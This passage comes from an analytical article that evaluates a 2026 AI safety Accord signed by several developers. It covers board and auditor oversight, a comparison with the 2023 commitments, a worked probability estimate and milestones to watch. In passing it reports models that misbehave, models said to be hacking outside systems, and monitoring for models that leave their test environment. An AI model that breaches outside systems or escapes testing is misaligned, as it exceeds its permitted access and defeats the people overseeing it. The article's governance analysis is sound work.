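2. The internal team recognises the problem and reports it.
3. The auditor can see enough to discover when the controls or the team have failed.
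4. The board committee makes the company fix the problem, even if this delays a product.
5. The fix works, and arrives before a worse incident.

The first step may be getting harder, since AISI found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. The fourth may have failed already. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, some people inside OpenAI saw the danger but couldn't get the company to act.

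This is probably the best argument for the Accord. It would send such warnings to directors who don't run the company, and an outside auditor could ask what became of the warnings. But OpenAI's board already had a safety committee, so a committee is evidently not enough. The directors also need to receive the warnings promptly and be willing to overrule the chief executive, and the Accord can't guarantee either.

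Barbry is right that an audit can't stop an incident while it is happening, but it can make one less likely if managers are more careful when they expect an honest report. Factories in the Gujarat experiment cut their pollution once their auditors no longer depended on them for work. Whether AI developers would respond the same way is unknown, and they would have little reason to if the auditor reported only to a friendly board.

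The Accord also doesn't cover some risks. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but didn't sign, and the Accord includes no Chinese developers. Its controls deal with biological and chemical threats, which are only part of what the public fears about people misusing AI, and they don't address the fear of losing jobs.

The Accord's effect on risk is still unproven. The January standards could make it easier to judge if the companies publish them and include figures, such as how quickly a monitor must catch a model that leaves its test environment. The number of reported incidents will be a poor guide at first, because better monitoring finds incidents that would once have gone unnoticed and might raise the count even if risk is falling.

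### Whether it cost them anything

Signing the accord required almost nothing of the companies. Anthropic, which had the best overall grade in the July AI Safety Index, and xAI, which got a failing grade, signed the same text on the same day. A signature therefore doesn't help outsiders tell a careful developer from a careless one.

The refusals by Microsoft and Amazon complicate this a little. If signing imposed no burden, they gave up some easy goodwill by declining. They may have thought the duties would become burdensome later, but they may equally have disliked the text or the other signatories.

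Carrying out the Accord could cost more. An auditor's fee is trivial for companies of this size, but a published list of failures could lose them customers and help a prosecutor. Delaying a profitable model because the auditor objected would be more expensive still, and no signatory has yet reported doing this. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the signing, and Anthropic explained its November pause by citing legislation it wanted, not the Accord. Neither decision is evidence that the Accord works, though both may be good evidence about the companies.

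### Compared with the promises of 2023

All the signatories except xAI had already made the 2023 commitments to the Biden White House. Nvidia joined in a second round that The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* described as similar in many ways to the first. Eleven companies that made the 2023 commitments, including Microsoft and Amazon, have not signed the Accord.

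| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | 16 in the end | 6 |
| **Deadlines** | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added two months after signing |
| **Testing for dangers** | Companies attack their own models to find flaws | Companies monitor models during training and deployment |
| **Models that enter outside systems** | No separate commitment | Controls should prevent it |
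| **Internal safety staff** | Companies empower their safety teams | A team checks the controls and the repairs |
| **Outside audit of the company's controls** | None | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| **Role for the board** | None | An independent committee receives the reports |
| **Public reporting** | Reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | No duty to publish the audit findings |
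| **Theft of model weights** | Three specific protections | Not among the four layers |
| **Rewards for outsiders who report flaws** | Yes | No |
| **Penalty** | None | None |

The Accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments, but it has more people checking. Nobody was responsible for checking the 2023 commitments, and the Accord's auditor and board committee could fix that.

But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the public may never see the result. A company could comply fully with the Accord and still leave outsiders with less to examine than they had under the 2023 commitments. The nuclear industry's inspectors also keep their grades confidential, but a regulator backs them, and the Accord has no regulator.

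The easiest improvement would be a promise to publish a short version of each audit, with dangerous details removed. The published version would list what the auditor examined, which controls failed, and the company's deadline for repairing them. The next most useful addition would be a written right for the auditor to report failures to the task force.

### Combining the evidence

Averaging the four checks would be a mistake because it would let a company make up for useless controls by filing paperwork on time. A better method is to estimate how much each new piece of evidence should change the probability that the Accord is substantive. The answer may differ among the six companies, so each needs a separate estimate.

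The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone initially sees a 30% chance that the Accord will make a particular company do something that lowers the risk. The odds are the chance that it will divided by the chance that it won't, which is 30/70, or about 0.43. For each new observation, the person multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that observation would be if the measure were substantive than if it were hollow.

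Nearly every company would sign whether or not its safety measure is substantive, so signing multiplies the odds that the measure is substantive by only 1.1. Naming an independent auditor on time is harder. If 80% of companies with a substantive measure would do it and 40% of the others would, the multiplier is 80/40, or 2. Publishing findings that include failures is harder still. If the figures for that are 40% and 10%, the multiplier is 4.

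0.43 × 1.1 × 2 × 4 ≈ 3.8

Odds of 3.8 to 1 are a chance of about 79%. The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting chance | After signing | After naming an independent auditor on time | After publishing findings that include failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 20% | 49% |
| **30%** | **32%** | **49%** | **79%** |
| 50% | 52% | 69% | 90% |

The starting chance should reflect the third check. Someone who doubts that anyone can monitor advanced AI reliably might start at 10%, and would still be undecided after all three observations. That is reasonable, because publishing failures mostly shows that a company is candid, and a candid company can still have controls that don't work.

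Missing evidence would also lower the chance that a measure is substantive. With the same invented figures, 20% of companies with a substantive measure would fail to name an auditor on time, compared with 60% of the others. A missed deadline would therefore divide the odds by three, reducing the chance from 32% to about 14%. If a company named its auditor but never published findings, the chance would fall from 49% to about 39%.

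The multiplication also assumes that each multiplier already takes the earlier observations into account, and the figures above probably don't. A company that hires a truly independent auditor may have agreed in the contract that the auditor can publish, so published findings are less surprising once outsiders know about the auditor. If companies with hollow measures and an independent auditor would publish failures 20% of the time instead of 10%, the last multiplier falls from 4 to 2 and the final chance falls from 79% to 65%. Pressure from the White House could have a similar effect by pushing careful and careless companies to take the same steps together.

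The reverse error is to count one event several times. Five articles about the 3 December timetable count as one observation, as do a company's press release and its chief executive's interview about the same auditor.

### What to watch for

The task force's 120 days, counted from the day it adopted its charter, end on 12 February 2027. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit, so the final date in this list, one year after the signing, is only a suggestion.

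| Date | Would count for the Accord | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | A company names its auditor and discloses who chose it, what it may see and whether it may publish | A company misses the deadline, or says it has an auditor but won't name it |
| **31 December 2026** | The internal team has a named head who can report directly to the board | An existing team gets a new name and no new powers |
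| **31 December 2026** | The roadmap gives a date and a test for each control | The roadmap lists research topics and intentions |
| **31 January 2027** | The minimum standards are public and include a result that would delay a release | The standards are secret, or every company already met them in September |
| **31 January 2027** | The board committee meets, and the company reports what it told managers to change | No meeting takes place, or the company confirms only that one did |
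| **12 February 2027** | The task force proposes legal duties or penalties based on the four layers | Officials cite the Accord as a reason not to legislate |
| **29 September 2027** | An auditor has published failures, and the company has repaired them or held back a model | No findings are public, or a model causes an incident through a weakness that the auditor had approved |
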